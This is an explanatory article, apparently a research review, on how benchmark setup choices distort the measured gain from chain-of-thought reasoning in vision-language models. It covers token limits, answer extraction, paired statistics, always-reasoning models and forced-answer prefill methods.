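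Images do not normally change in the middle of a reply, so the size of these drops does not indicate how much accuracy models lose on ordinary benchmarks. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse test, keeping the image and adding misleading text. A wrong caption, or a wrong opening to the model's own reasoning, substantially lowered the accuracy of open reasoning-tuned models. Adding an "I'm not sure" option tended to lower accuracy further. Closed commercial models made the same kinds of mistakes but were much less affected by the misleading text, so reasoning in words does not inevitably cause this weakness.

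### Sending the model back to the image

Bi and colleagues found a way to reduce the problem without retraining. They first measured how much easier each token of a trace was to predict with the real image than with random noise in its place. For most of their length, correct traces benefited more from the real image than wrong ones did. The researchers then collected phrases that coincided with strong use of the image, and also collected signs of hesitation such as "hmm" and "wait". When a sign of hesitation appears in a new trace, the method inserts a phrase such as "Looking back at the image". It inserts at most one phrase within a set number of tokens, and none once the final answer has begun.

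The table shows the results for the Qwen3-VL thinking models on MMMU.

| Size | Usual thinking (%) | With lookback phrases (%) | Tokens used, relative to usual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 67.0 | 69.7 | 57.2 |
| 8B | 70.3 | 73.0 | 62.1 |
| 32B | 75.3 | 81.7 | 66.2 |

Shorter traces alone probably do not explain these gains. Three other methods, which cut or filter reasoning without sending the model back to the image, also used fewer tokens but scored lower than usual thinking at every size. Bi and colleagues chose their phrases using the same MMMU questions, which could inflate the MMMU results, but their method also added 1.2 to 5.2 points on five other benchmarks.

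Inserted lookback phrases succeed under easier conditions than those of the image-swap test. They are added when the model already shows uncertainty, they often name the detail to re-examine, and the model doesn't have to overturn a whole reasoning trace about a different picture.

Another option is to reason only when it is likely to help. *Does Reasoning Improve Seeing?*, a study presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, labelled questions by whether thinking improved a model's accuracy on them. A simple statistical probe could predict that label from activity in the final layer of InternVL and Qwen3-VL models, and the signal was clearer in thinking models than in Instruct ones. The researchers traced the signal to particular attention heads. Strengthening or weakening those heads shifted the balance between perception and reasoning and raised accuracy by up to 5.3%.

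## How much of the measured gap comes from the test setup and chance?

A gain or loss of 2 or 3 percentage points can easily come from the test setup or chance. Chance alone can move the measured gain by about 2 points on a benchmark of about 1,700 questions, and by about 6 points on a 200-question task. The setup can have a larger effect if it cuts replies short or misreads the answers in them. Readers cannot tell whether this happened from a model's accuracy with and without chain-of-thought.

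### Replies that run out of tokens

Every test sets a token budget, the maximum length of a reply, including any reasoning. The software cuts off any reply that reaches this limit. The final answer usually comes last, so long, correct reasoning can be cut off before the model gives its answer, and the test marks it wrong. A direct answer takes only a few tokens and rarely reaches the limit, so a small budget mainly lowers the score with reasoning.

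Suppose a model would score 60% with direct answers and 65% with unlimited reasoning. If a token limit cuts off a tenth of its reasoning traces, and half of those would have been correct, the CoT score falls to 60% and the gain disappears.

Bi and colleagues compared the budgets that several evaluation toolkits set for MMMU's validation questions. A toolkit is software that runs models on benchmarks and scores their replies.

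| Toolkit or study | Year | Ordinary models (tokens) | Reasoning models (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMMs-Eval | 2024 | 128 | 128 |
| EvalScope | 2024 | 512 | 512 |
| VLMEvalKit | 2024 | 512 | 512 |
| NeMo | 2025 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| VHELM | 2024 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Vals AI | 2025 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Bi and colleagues | 2025 | 16,384 | 32,768 |

The smallest token limits are too short for many ordinary models, let alone reasoning-tuned ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's replies on *MME-Reasoning* averaged 443 tokens, so a limit of 128 would probably have cut off most of them.

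A tight limit on reply length is most likely to cut off small models. Bi and colleagues found that 4B models wrote the longest replies and 32B models the shortest, at every level of difficulty. A low limit could therefore make it look as if reasoning helps only large models. Thinking also lengthened replies most on medium and hard questions and when the answer was wrong, so many of the replies that a limit cuts off would have been wrong anyway.

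Token limits have grown since 2024, but they still differ widely between toolkits. The February 2026 release notes for version 0.7 of LMMs-Eval include example configurations for MMMU with a limit of 1,024 tokens. NVIDIA packages VLMEvalKit with a limit of 2,048 tokens for AI2D, a benchmark of science diagrams. NVIDIA's documentation page *Evaluation of Reasoning Models* includes an example for a reasoning model that allows 32,768 tokens. EvalScope now treats the limit as an optional setting that depends on the model.

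A researcher who keeps a toolkit's default limit may therefore accidentally cut off a reasoning model's output. The same limit may also have to cover very different tasks. According to LMMs-Eval's *User Guide*, generation settings given at the start of a run apply to every task that asks for a written reply. To set a different limit for one task, the researcher has to edit that task's file.

Even a limit of about 32,000 tokens can be too low. On *OVO-S-Bench*, the benchmark of spatial questions about long videos, three Qwen3.5 models gave about 5,000 replies in thinking mode, and 591 of them (nearly 12%) ran past that limit without reaching an answer. Random guessing scores 31.3% on this benchmark, so a guess in place of each missing answer would have raised the models' average accuracy by 3 to 4 points, about as much as thinking added to their scores.

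A larger budget might not have recovered those points, since a model that keeps repeating itself may never reach an answer. The failures also matter to users, but failing to finish is different from reasoning to a wrong answer.

A reply can also lose its ending when it is saved, after the model has finished. According to the documentation for OpenCompass' *VLMEvalKit*, an Excel cell holds only 32,767 characters, or roughly 8,000 tokens of English. Since September 2025 the toolkit has offered a file format without this limit, but the user has to turn it on.

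### Finding the answer in the reply

Once the model finishes its response, the toolkit has to find the answer in it. The simplest method is pattern matching, which searches for set text such as "Answer: C" on the last line. This takes little compute and gives the same result each time, but it can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. Vals AI (2026), a company that evaluates models, had to change its pattern for MMMU-Pro because some models used Markdown, a notation for bold text and headings.

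Some scores suggest that this step, or another part of the setup, failed. In Vals AI's test, which used four-option questions, Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.77%, while the cheaper Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.91%. Vals AI gives no explanation. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the Plus result more likely reflects missing or unread answers than an inability to solve any of the questions.

Reasoning models often ignored instructions about answer format when the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's FlagEval team tested them on newly collected text and image questions (*FlagEval Findings Report*, 2025). Some put the answer in a box, as they would for a mathematics problem. On college questions in text, Gemini 2.5 Pro ignored format instructions in 12.5% of the cases the team could grade. The team warns that this may have slightly lowered the model's score of 51.8%, which was below the 54.9%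 of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Pattern matching can also give credit for wrong answers. The FlagEval team first graded answers to questions about diagrams by searching each reply for key phrases. Long replies mentioned so many of the numbers and names in a diagram that they frequently included the correct one by accident, so the team switched to using a language model to compare each reply with the reference answer.

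This error usually favours the condition with reasoning, because its replies tend to be longer. It can also favour the condition without reasoning when those replies are longer. On word puzzles, many models with thinking turned off listed every candidate they could produce. A simple search for the correct word would have given credit for any list that contained it, hiding part of the gain from thinking. The team avoided this by extracting the final answer before checking it.

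A language-model judge handles varied wording better, but it also makes mistakes, and its results can change with the software. In August 2025, OpenCompass changed VLMEvalKit to send more replies to a language model for answer extraction. Scores on multiple-choice benchmarks rose slightly, although the change affected only the marking. If a team ran its direct condition before such an update and its CoT condition afterwards, part of the measured gain would come from the update.

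The toolkit also has to separate the reasoning trace from the answer. If it searches the whole text, it may pick up an option that the model considered and rejected. VLMEvalKit can separate the two, but the user has to turn this on, which OpenCompass strongly recommends for thinking models. Before version 0.7, LMMs-Eval handled this step in separate code for individual models, so the treatment could vary between models. It now removes the trace with shared code for all models.

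### When the answer differs from the reasoning

A score may not reflect the model's reasoning even when the answer is extracted perfectly. The FlagEval team found replies whose stated answer differed from the conclusion of the reasoning trace. It scored only the stated answer, as benchmarks normally do.

| Model | Mismatch on spatial questions with images (%) | Mismatch on word puzzles in text (%) |
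|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| QVQ-72B-Preview | 2.1 | Not tested |

The rates for spatial questions come from 35 questions, each run four times, so they amount to only two to four replies per model. GPT-4.1-mini identified the mismatches. For the Gemini models, it had only summaries of the reasoning, so some apparent mismatches could come from steps the summaries left out.

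A mismatch between the written reasoning and the answer can raise a score as well as lower it. On one word puzzle, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning ended with a wrong solution, but the model then gave the correct answer, which did not appear in the summary. On a college question with an image, Claude Sonnet 4 made an error in its trace but still answered correctly. Both answers count as successes for reasoning in the CoT gain, though the written reasoning does not support either one.

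### How much can change by chance

A benchmark is a sample of the questions researchers could have asked, and another sample would give a somewhat different gain. Three numbers are enough to estimate this uncertainty: the number of questions the model gets right only with CoT (b), the number it gets right only without CoT (c), and the total number of questions (n).

- Gain = (b − c) / n
- Standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

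The formula counts each question as +1 if reasoning corrected the answer, −1 if it made the answer wrong, and 0 if the result stayed the same. The gain is the average of these values, and the standard error measures how much that average would typically vary between samples of questions. The gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval.

Suppose a model takes a hypothetical test with 1,730 questions, the number in each format of MMMU-Pro, and gets 190 questions right only with CoT and 140 right only without it. The gain from CoT is 50/1,730, or 2.9 points. The standard error is √(330 − 50²/1,730)/1,730, or 1.05 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 4.9 points. The gain is probably real, but it could be small or fairly large.

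The paired calculation is more precise because both runs used the same questions, and most of these are easy for the model in both runs or hard in both. A common mistake is to treat the runs as if they used different questions. With accuracy near 50%, the standard error would then be √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/1,730), or 1.70 points, and the interval would run from −0.4 to 6.2, which no longer rules out a gain of zero.

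Readers usually can't do the paired calculation themselves, because it requires b + c and two accuracy figures give only b − c. If the model had got 55 questions right only with CoT (b) and 5 right only without it (c), the gain would still be 2.9 points, but the interval would be much narrower, from 2.0 to 3.8.

Chance affects scores much more on small benchmarks. If the same share of answers changed on a 200-question task, the standard error would be about 3.1 points, so a single model would need a gain or loss of about 6 points to stand out from chance. Most tasks Jin and colleagues used are this size. Their averages across 14 models vary less by chance than one model's result, but more than an average of 14 separate experiments would, because all the models answered the same questions.

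Large sets of comparisons also produce some false positives. Kancheti and colleagues compared prompts in 91 pairings of an open model with a spatial benchmark. If CoT had no effect, four or five of those pairings would still be expected to fall outside their 95% range.

A model can also give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. Many reasoning models run at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. NVIDIA's example for reasoning models uses 0.6, while its VLMEvalKit configuration uses 0. On the FlagEval team's 35 spatial questions, o4-mini at medium effort averaged 32.1% over four runs, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points between runs. On the same questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 32.9% with thinking and 36.4% without it, a difference of about one question.

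Repeated runs reduce this randomness, but they do not add new questions. A study with ten runs per question should average the results for each question before comparing the two conditions across questions, because treating every run as a separate question would make the interval far too narrow. Running the direct condition twice shows how many answers change when the prompt stays the same. Version 0.6 of LMMs-Eval, from February 2026, added confidence intervals and a paired t-test, which applies the same logic as the formula above.

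### Which score gets published

Yue and colleagues published only the higher of each model's direct and CoT scores in their main MMMU-Pro results. Readers can therefore see how well a model does with the better of the two prompts, but not whether reasoning raised or lowered its score. The results can also rank one model's CoT score against another model's direct score.

Picking the higher score also inflates the result slightly. Suppose the two prompts are equally good, so any difference between their scores is due to chance. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. If the difference is normally distributed with standard error s, the expected gap is √(2/π) × s, or about 0.8s, so publishing the higher score adds about 0.4s on average.

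In the 1,730-question example, s is 1.05 points, so the rule adds about 0.4 points. On the 200-question task it would add about 1.2. It adds nothing to the score of a model tested with only one prompt. The inflation shrinks when one prompt is clearly better, because chance then rarely decides which score is higher, and it is negligible for a gain as large as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

Other evaluators use only a CoT prompt. Vals AI's instructions for MMMU-Pro end with "Think step by step before answering", and EvalScope uses the same sentence in its template. This treats all models the same, but the results cannot show a CoT gain, and a model that does better with direct answers scores lower than it could have.

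A CoT-only rule also changes what "non-thinking" means. Vals AI lists nine pairs of thinking and non-thinking results, and both runs in each pair were told to think step by step. Thinking scored higher in all nine, by 1.3 to 9.4 points. These gains therefore measure what a thinking mode adds to a CoT prompt, and the gain over a direct answer could be larger or smaller.

Scores reported under the same benchmark name may come from different versions of the questions. Yue and colleagues calculate the overall MMMU-Pro score from the ten-option and screenshot formats, while Vals AI and, by default, EvalScope use four options. In the original study, GPT-4o scored 64.7% with four options and 54.0% with ten. Comparing a direct score on the ten-option format with a CoT score on the four-option format could therefore show a gain of more than 10 points even if reasoning had no effect.

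### What a paper needs to report

A CoT gain is interpretable only if the paper reports the following for both conditions:

- **Instructions and settings:** the full prompts, any prefill, the exact model version, and the thinking mode or effort level.
- **Actual reasoning:** the average number of output tokens, including hidden ones.
- **Token budget:** the limit and the share of replies that reached it.
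- **Marking:** the extraction pattern or judge model, the toolkit version, whether the toolkit removed the trace first, and the share of replies in which it found no answer.
- **Questions:** the benchmark version, the number of answer options and the number of questions.
- **Sampling:** the temperature and the number of runs per question.
- **Results:** both scores for every model, with b and c or the result for each question.

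## Why do some models reason whatever the prompt says?

A model may reason even when the prompt asks for a direct answer. Its developer may have trained it only on replies with reasoning, its chat template may start the reasoning for it, or its provider may offer no way to turn reasoning off. Even with its thinking mode off, a model may write its reasoning into the answer. All of this distorts a benchmark's direct-answer score, which, depending on the cause, can make the gain from chain-of-thought (CoT) look larger than it is or hide it.

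An always-reasoning model has no supported setting that reliably turns reasoning off. In late 2026, these models include some of the strongest that accept images, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Training without direct answers

In a common version of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the better-than-average replies more likely. Many developers give points both for a correct answer and for the right format, which is a reasoning trace between two markers followed by the answer.

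Rewarding a model for format can train it to stop answering directly, even when its direct answers are right. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the right format earns 0.5. The model writes four correct replies, three with a reasoning trace and one without. The replies with a trace earn 1.5 points each and the direct reply earns 1, so the average is 1.375. The direct reply is correct but scores below average, so training makes such replies rarer. Once the model stops writing them, training can no longer reinforce them. Developers often begin training with worked examples that all contain a trace, which also makes direct replies rarer.

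GThinker, one of the eight reasoning models tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored much lower without a CoT prompt. Kancheti and colleagues tested it with three prompts on their spatial benchmarks. It averaged 62.52% with the CoT prompt from its own training, 59.57% with a more general CoT prompt, and 39.38% with the base prompt, which does not ask for reasoning.

Much of that drop came from replies that contained no answer. Given a question about which of two items is larger, for example, GThinker wrote a marker that normally introduces a tool call, then blank lines until the run ended. The test always took the most probable next token, so once a blank line made another blank line most likely, the model could not produce anything else.

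GThinker's score of 39.38% partly measures how often it gave a usable answer, because some of its replies were blank or malformed. If its usable replies were right at its usual rate of 62.52%, roughly 63% of its replies were usable (39.38/62.52 ≈ 0.63). Although the score is close to the 38.83% that random guessing would get on these benchmarks, the model was not simply guessing.

The other seven models' scores changed by less than 2 points between the two prompts, so training on reasoning traces does not always cause a collapse. Some may have learned to answer directly, while others may have kept reasoning because the base prompt did not forbid it.

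*Think or Not?* (2025) describes a training method that keeps vision-language models able to answer without reasoning first. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the models on examples in which they had emptied some of the reasoning traces at random. The models therefore began reinforcement learning able to reply with or without reasoning, and the training could reward a direct answer whenever it was correct. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the method shortened replies by up to 90% without lowering accuracy.

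This shows that some models always reason because of their training data and rewards, and that developers can avoid it. However, testers still cannot isolate the effect of reasoning by comparing the model's direct replies with its reasoned ones. The model learns to choose when to skip the trace, and it would tend to skip it on questions that are easy for it, so the comparison would be between easy questions and hard ones.

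### Templates that start the reasoning

A chat template surrounds the user's message, and the model continues from the end of that template. Any text at the end of the template therefore acts as the start of the model's reply.

Alibaba publishes a template with the weights of each Qwen model. The table describes how the templates of three models end, with Qwen3 in both of its modes.

| Model and setting | Text after the user's message |
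|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | A marker that opens the model's turn |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | The same marker, then one that opens a reasoning trace |
| Qwen3, thinking on | A marker that opens the model's turn |
| Qwen3, thinking off | The same marker, then an empty reasoning trace that is already closed |

The chat template for Qwen3-VL Thinking ends with a marker that opens a reasoning trace, so the model's first token is already inside the trace. A request for a direct answer comes before the marker and cannot remove it. The model could close the trace immediately, but its training makes that unlikely.

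Qwen3 is a hybrid model. With thinking on, it writes the opening marker itself. With thinking off, the template supplies an empty trace, and the model continues as if it had finished reasoning. This works because Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on replies with empty traces. A tester can add the same empty trace to the template of a thinking-only model, but that model may not have learned how to continue after one.

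The template can also cause scoring errors. Because the opening marker is part of the input, a Qwen3-VL Thinking model's reply contains only the closing marker. A scoring program that looks for both markers will not recognize the trace and may search all of the reasoning for an answer. If the model reaches its token limit before the trace ends, the reply contains no marker, and a program that checks for markers could count thousands of tokens of reasoning as a direct reply.

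One suggested fix for visible reasoning, in the Google developer forum thread *Disable thinking for Gemma 4*, is to delete any text between the markers that enclose it. This hides the reasoning from the reader, but the model still reasons before answering.

Anyone who runs a model's published weights can edit the template, but customers who use a model through a company's online interface can usually change only the settings the company offers.

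### Providers that offer no off switch

Most providers now let customers choose a level of reasoning, but the lowest level often doesn't turn reasoning off. The table gives the documented settings for several recent models, including whether customers can use a prefill. "Unclear" marks points that the companies' guides to these settings leave open.

| Model | Lowest level | Default level | Prefill |
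|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Low | High | Rejected |
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | Medium | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | None | Medium | Unclear |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | High | Unclear |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | Medium | Unclear |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Low | Max | Allowed |

Anthropic has the strictest rules. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, requests that disable thinking or include a prefill return an error. The model controls when and how much it thinks, and the customer can only set the effort level. "Always on" therefore means that customers cannot prevent reasoning, though the model may reason very little on an easy question.

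Rewording the prompt does not reliably stop a model from reasoning. Anthropic found that a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Claude Fable 5.1 from thinking, but did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. A benchmark that uses the same direct prompt for both versions could therefore get mostly direct answers from Fable 5.1 and reasoned answers from Fable 5.2.

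Google Cloud states that customers cannot turn thinking off for Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Several smaller Google models have a "minimal" thinking level, which Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes as matching no thinking for most queries. But the guide also warns that this level "does not guarantee that thinking is off". The levels are relative allowances, so they do not fix how many tokens a model uses.

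According to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*, reasoning can be set to "none" on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI recommends Terra for visual reasoning, among other uses, so testers can still compare scores with and without reasoning on a recent OpenAI model that handles images. They can't do this on the most capable model in the guide.

Users cannot turn off thinking in any model in Moonshot AI's K3 series, including K3.1 Pro. The company states, "You can't — K3 always thinks." Unlike Anthropic, it allows prefill, and its *Use Kimi API's Partial Mode* explains how to make K3 begin its reply with a given text, such as a customer service robot's greeting. The document does not specify whether K3 still reasons before continuing that text, so a tester could not assume that a prefilled answer was produced without reasoning.

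A "low" effort setting can mean almost no reasoning for one model and several paragraphs for another. At that setting, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 14 thinking tokens on *Humanity's First Exam*, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen averaged 601.

An average of 14 tokens per question could mean that the model writes a few words every time, or that it writes no reasoning on 95% of questions and 280 tokens on the rest. The second case would be close to a direct-answer test on most questions, but not on the ones the model found hard. A tester would need the token count for each question to tell the two cases apart.

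Low effort is also a poor substitute for a weak baseline or one without reasoning. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 at low effort often outperforms earlier models at "xhigh", one of their top effort settings.

### Off switches that come and go

In several families, customers can reduce reasoning further on an older model than on its successor. Moonshot AI lets customers turn thinking off for Kimi K2.6, but not for K3. OpenAI offers "none" for GPT-6 Sol, but not for GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists "minimal" as a level for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the lowest level for versions 3.7 and 3.8 is "low".

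According to Microsoft, however, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 introduced a reasoning effort setting of "none" and made it the default. Earlier OpenAI reasoning models defaulted to medium effort. A test script that left the setting alone would therefore have tested GPT-5 with reasoning and GPT-5.1 without it, and readers could easily mistake the difference in scores for a change in the models' ability.

Default effort levels can differ even between models from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 to high, and both always have thinking on. If a test compares them without specifying an effort level, any difference in their scores may be partly due to the different amounts of reasoning.

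In their statements about these limits, the companies give advice but no reasons. Moonshot AI suggests low effort if the reasoning takes too long, and OpenAI tells customers to replace "none" with "low" when they move to Astra. Anthropic advises lowering the effort level and removing prompt lines that ask for less thinking. One possible explanation is that developers trained some of these models to answer only after reasoning, so turning reasoning off would cause failures like GThinker's. This is a guess, and it fits Fable 5.2 less well because that model already decides when to think.

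A small token limit is also riskier when reasoning can't be turned off. Thinking tokens count towards the limit for Claude, Gemini and Kimi models, so a tester who allows only a few dozen tokens for a one-letter answer may get a blank reply. Anthropic warns customers moving from Fable 5.1 about this, because a line in the prompt had usually kept that model's replies short.

### Reasoning that moves into the answer

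A working off switch removes the separate reasoning trace, but the model can still reason in its visible reply. Lei and colleagues studied this in six language models, using yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended text questions. The earlier figures from their study covered only multiple-choice questions, and the problem was much worse on open-ended ones.

The researchers split each reply into the final answer and the text before it. They then used three measures:

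- **Empty-Thinking Rate:** the percentage of replies that contain only the answer. Even a harmless opening such as "Let me think about this" disqualifies a reply.
- **Question–Pre-answer Relevance:** how closely the text before the answer relates to the question. A separate model turns the question and the text into lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. A reply with no such text scores 0.
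- **Explicit Inference Rate:** the percentage of replies whose text before the answer contains at least one step of reasoning, such as a calculation, a comparison or ruling out an option.

The measures differ because text before an answer is not always reasoning. If the question is 42 + 79, a model might repeat the question before answering. That reply fails the answer-only test, and the added text is highly relevant, but it includes no inference. The text "40 + 70 = 110 and 2 + 9 = 11" does include inference, although it is very short. Counting tokens alone could fail to distinguish repetition from inference.

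The researchers used GPT-5.5 to judge whether each reply contained inference. They gave it only the question and the text before the answer, and withheld the name of the tested model, the test condition and whether the answer was correct. From a sample of 600 replies, five people labelled the 402 that had text before the answer. Their labels agreed with GPT-5.5's in 98.8% of cases on average. The measure cannot detect computation that a model does not write out.

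The table shows how often replies from the six models contained explicit inference. Thinking was off in both conditions, except for Gemini-3-Flash, where it was set to its lowest level.

| Question type | No added instruction (%) | Told to answer without any reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.15 | 0.12 |
| Multiple-choice | 45.57 | 5.39 |
| Open-ended | 99.69 | 62.00 |

With thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still included explicit inference in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. On these questions, turning thinking off mostly moved the model's reasoning into the reply rather than removing it.

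In the five models that let customers disable thinking completely, strict instructions raised the share of open-ended replies that contained only an answer from near zero to roughly 40%, but lowered average accuracy by about 15 percentage points. If the whole loss came from those replies, their accuracy fell by more than 35 points (15/0.4 = 37.5). The true figure is probably smaller, because the instructions also changed many of the replies that still contained text besides the answer.

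This loss suggests that the visible text helped produce correct answers. It also means that a high score with thinking off is not evidence that a model can solve a problem without writing out the steps.

Lei and colleagues then changed only the form of the question, to check that the pattern did not come from using different benchmarks. They rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers as yes/no questions about a proposed answer, or as open questions with no options. Qwen3-32B answered each version with thinking off.

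| Form of the question | Accuracy (%) | Replies with only an answer (%) | Replies with explicit inference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 78.9 | 62.5 | 36.90 |
| Multiple-choice | 77.8 | 10.5 | 86.95 |
| Open-ended | 52.6 | 0.0 | 90.14 |

The accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because guessing scores much higher on yes/no questions. The other two columns show that the same model reasoned in most replies or only a minority depending on how the answer was requested, even though the setting and the underlying problems were the same.

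Whether a model answers directly also depends on the subject. On the four-option questions of MMLU, a broad text exam, Qwen3-32B gave only an answer in 95.5% of its humanities replies but in 36.4% of those on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost never did, at 1.7% and 0.3% respectively. A column of scores headed "thinking off" would therefore be based mostly on direct answers for Qwen3-32B in the humanities, but on almost none for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in either area.

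These results come from text, and the rates may differ when a model also receives an image. If the pattern holds with images, it would matter for vision benchmarks such as MMMU, which covers many of the same subjects. Step-by-step reasoning tends to help most in technical subjects, which is also where Lei and colleagues' models most often reasoned with thinking off. Scores meant to reflect direct answers would then be too high in the subjects where the real gain from CoT is largest.

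### The direct-answer column in a benchmark table

A benchmark table should leave the direct-answer cell empty for a model that reasons regardless of the prompt. Researchers often fill the cell with another score instead, and the resulting error depends on why the model reasoned.

| Situation | What the "direct" score contains | Effect on the measured CoT gain |
|---|---|---|
| GThinker with a base prompt | Many unusable replies, marked wrong | Far too large |
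| Qwen3-VL Thinking with its usual template | A second set of reasoned answers | Close to zero |
| Claude Fable 5.2 at low effort | Answers after less reasoning | Reflects only the additional reasoning |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking off | Reasoned answers without a separate trace | Usually too close to zero |

For a mixture of direct and reasoned replies, a simple formula gives the size of the error. Let p be the share of supposedly direct replies that contain reasoning. If that reasoning is as useful as a full trace, and the model uses it equally often on all kinds of questions, then:

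Measured gain = (1 − p) × true gain

At the 45.57% rate that Lei and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions, a true gain or loss of 10 points would appear as about 5.4. Models probably reason more often on questions where it helps, which would shrink a real gain further than the formula predicts.

Unusable replies from one model can change the conclusion about a whole group. Across the eight reasoning-tuned models that Kancheti and colleagues tested with both prompts, the average CoT gain is +2.2 points. Without GThinker, it is −0.8 points. The first figure alone would wrongly suggest that reasoning generally helps these models on spatial questions.

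Leaving the cell empty avoids these errors, but direct comparisons then cover only models whose reasoning can be turned off. This excludes Claude Fable 5.2, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, so a finding about CoT gains from the remaining models may not apply to these three. Filling their cells with scores from an Instruct release or an older model would again mean comparing different weights.

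## What can be measured when a model always reasons?

No test gives the exact direct-answer score of an always-reasoning model, because such a model doesn't answer directly in normal use. Researchers can approximate the score by forcing an answer before the reasoning trace begins, scoring the base model instead, comparing levels of reasoning effort, training the model until its traces almost disappear, or counting the questions it can answer without a trace. Each method measures something slightly different from the chain-of-thought (CoT) gain, and several of them need access to the model's weights.

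### Forcing an answer

Caldarella and colleagues used their prefill, which announces that the model has found the answer and opens a box for it, to test how much of its trace a reasoning-tuned model needs. They followed these steps:

1. The model answers a question as usual and writes a full trace.
2. A program splits the trace into steps at the line breaks.
3. The program cuts the trace after every step, and once before the first step, and adds the prefill to each shortened trace.
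4. The model continues from the prefill and gives an answer.
5. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, extracts each answer, and the program checks it against the answer key.

Cutting the reasoning trace before its first step removes all of it, so the resulting score can stand in for a direct-answer score. The table shows this score for two of the five models tested. AI2D consists of science diagrams, MMStar is a general test with questions designed to require the image, and MathVerse covers mathematics with figures.

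| Model | Benchmark | Forced answer, no trace (%) | Usual reasoning (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Eureka | AI2D | 82.1 | 82.8 | +0.7 |
| MM-Eureka | MMStar | 60.3 | 64.0 | +3.7 |
| MM-Eureka | MathVerse | 38.6 | 48.2 | +9.6 |
| R1-VL | AI2D | 79.6 | 80.3 | +0.7 |
| R1-VL | MMStar | 54.5 | 58.5 | +4.0 |
| R1-VL | MathVerse | 26.2 | 52.8 | +26.6 |

Both models did almost as well on science diagrams without a reasoning trace as with one, but much worse on mathematics. Another model, ThinkLite-VL, scored slightly higher on VMCBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, when forced to answer directly than when it reasoned as usual (75.7% compared with 75.1%).

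A forced score may be lower than the model would have reached had it also been trained to answer directly. These models learned to write a trace first, so a reply that opens with an answer box differs from what they were trained to produce. Some of R1-VL's 26.6-point gain on MathVerse could come from this mismatch. The prefill did not stop R1-VL from answering in general, since it lowered the model's AI2D score by only 0.7 points. But AI2D questions only require choosing an option, while some MathVerse questions require the model to produce a value.

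To check whether their results depended on the details of the method, Caldarella and colleagues repeated the test on one model with a reworded prefill, three random seeds and a second answer extractor. The number of steps each question needed stayed similar, though rewording the prefill had the largest effect. The check shows that two similar prefills give similar results, but both put the model in the same unfamiliar state.

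### Correct answers that the model later abandons

Cutting the trace at every step also shows when a model had the right answer and lost it. Caldarella and colleagues call this "harmful overthinking". In one example, a model asked to count bricks had the correct answer, 6, partway through its trace. It then wrongly stated that two bricks were missing on the right side, and answered 5. When a model keeps reasoning after reaching the correct answer but does not lose it, they call it "verbose overthinking", which wastes tokens without lowering the score.

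Suppose a test could stop each trace at the first step from which the model gives the correct answer. Every question that the model normally gets right would still count as right, and so would every question on which it abandoned a correct answer. Therefore:

Score at the first correct step = usual score + share of questions with harmful overthinking

For MM-Eureka on MathVerse, this gives 48.2 + 11.3 = 59.5%. For R1-VL, it gives 52.8 + 15.7 = 68.5%.

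These scores are upper bounds because a tester needs the answer key to know where to stop the reasoning. Like pass@10, they also count lucky guesses. Successive cuts of a trace share most of their text, so the guesses are not independent, but a trace with 20 steps still gives the model many chances to guess correctly.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain all the cases in which a model reaches a correct answer and then abandons it. Of the questions a model answered correctly at some point, it later abandoned the correct answer on about 24% of those without options and 11% of the multiple-choice ones. If luck were the main cause, the rate should be higher for multiple-choice questions, which are easier to guess. Models also abandon correct answers on text-only questions from AIME 2025, a mathematics contest whose answers are hard to guess because they are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Stopping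 at the first correct step raised Qwen3's score from 58.3% to 91.7%, although the contest has only 30 questions.

A stopping rule that works without the answer key did not produce this gain. Caldarella and colleagues stopped the trace once the model's answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps in a row. Requiring five steps shortened the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9 but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Requiring two lowered accuracy to 63.2%. A model may keep the same wrong answer for a few steps before correcting it, and the rule then stops the trace too early.

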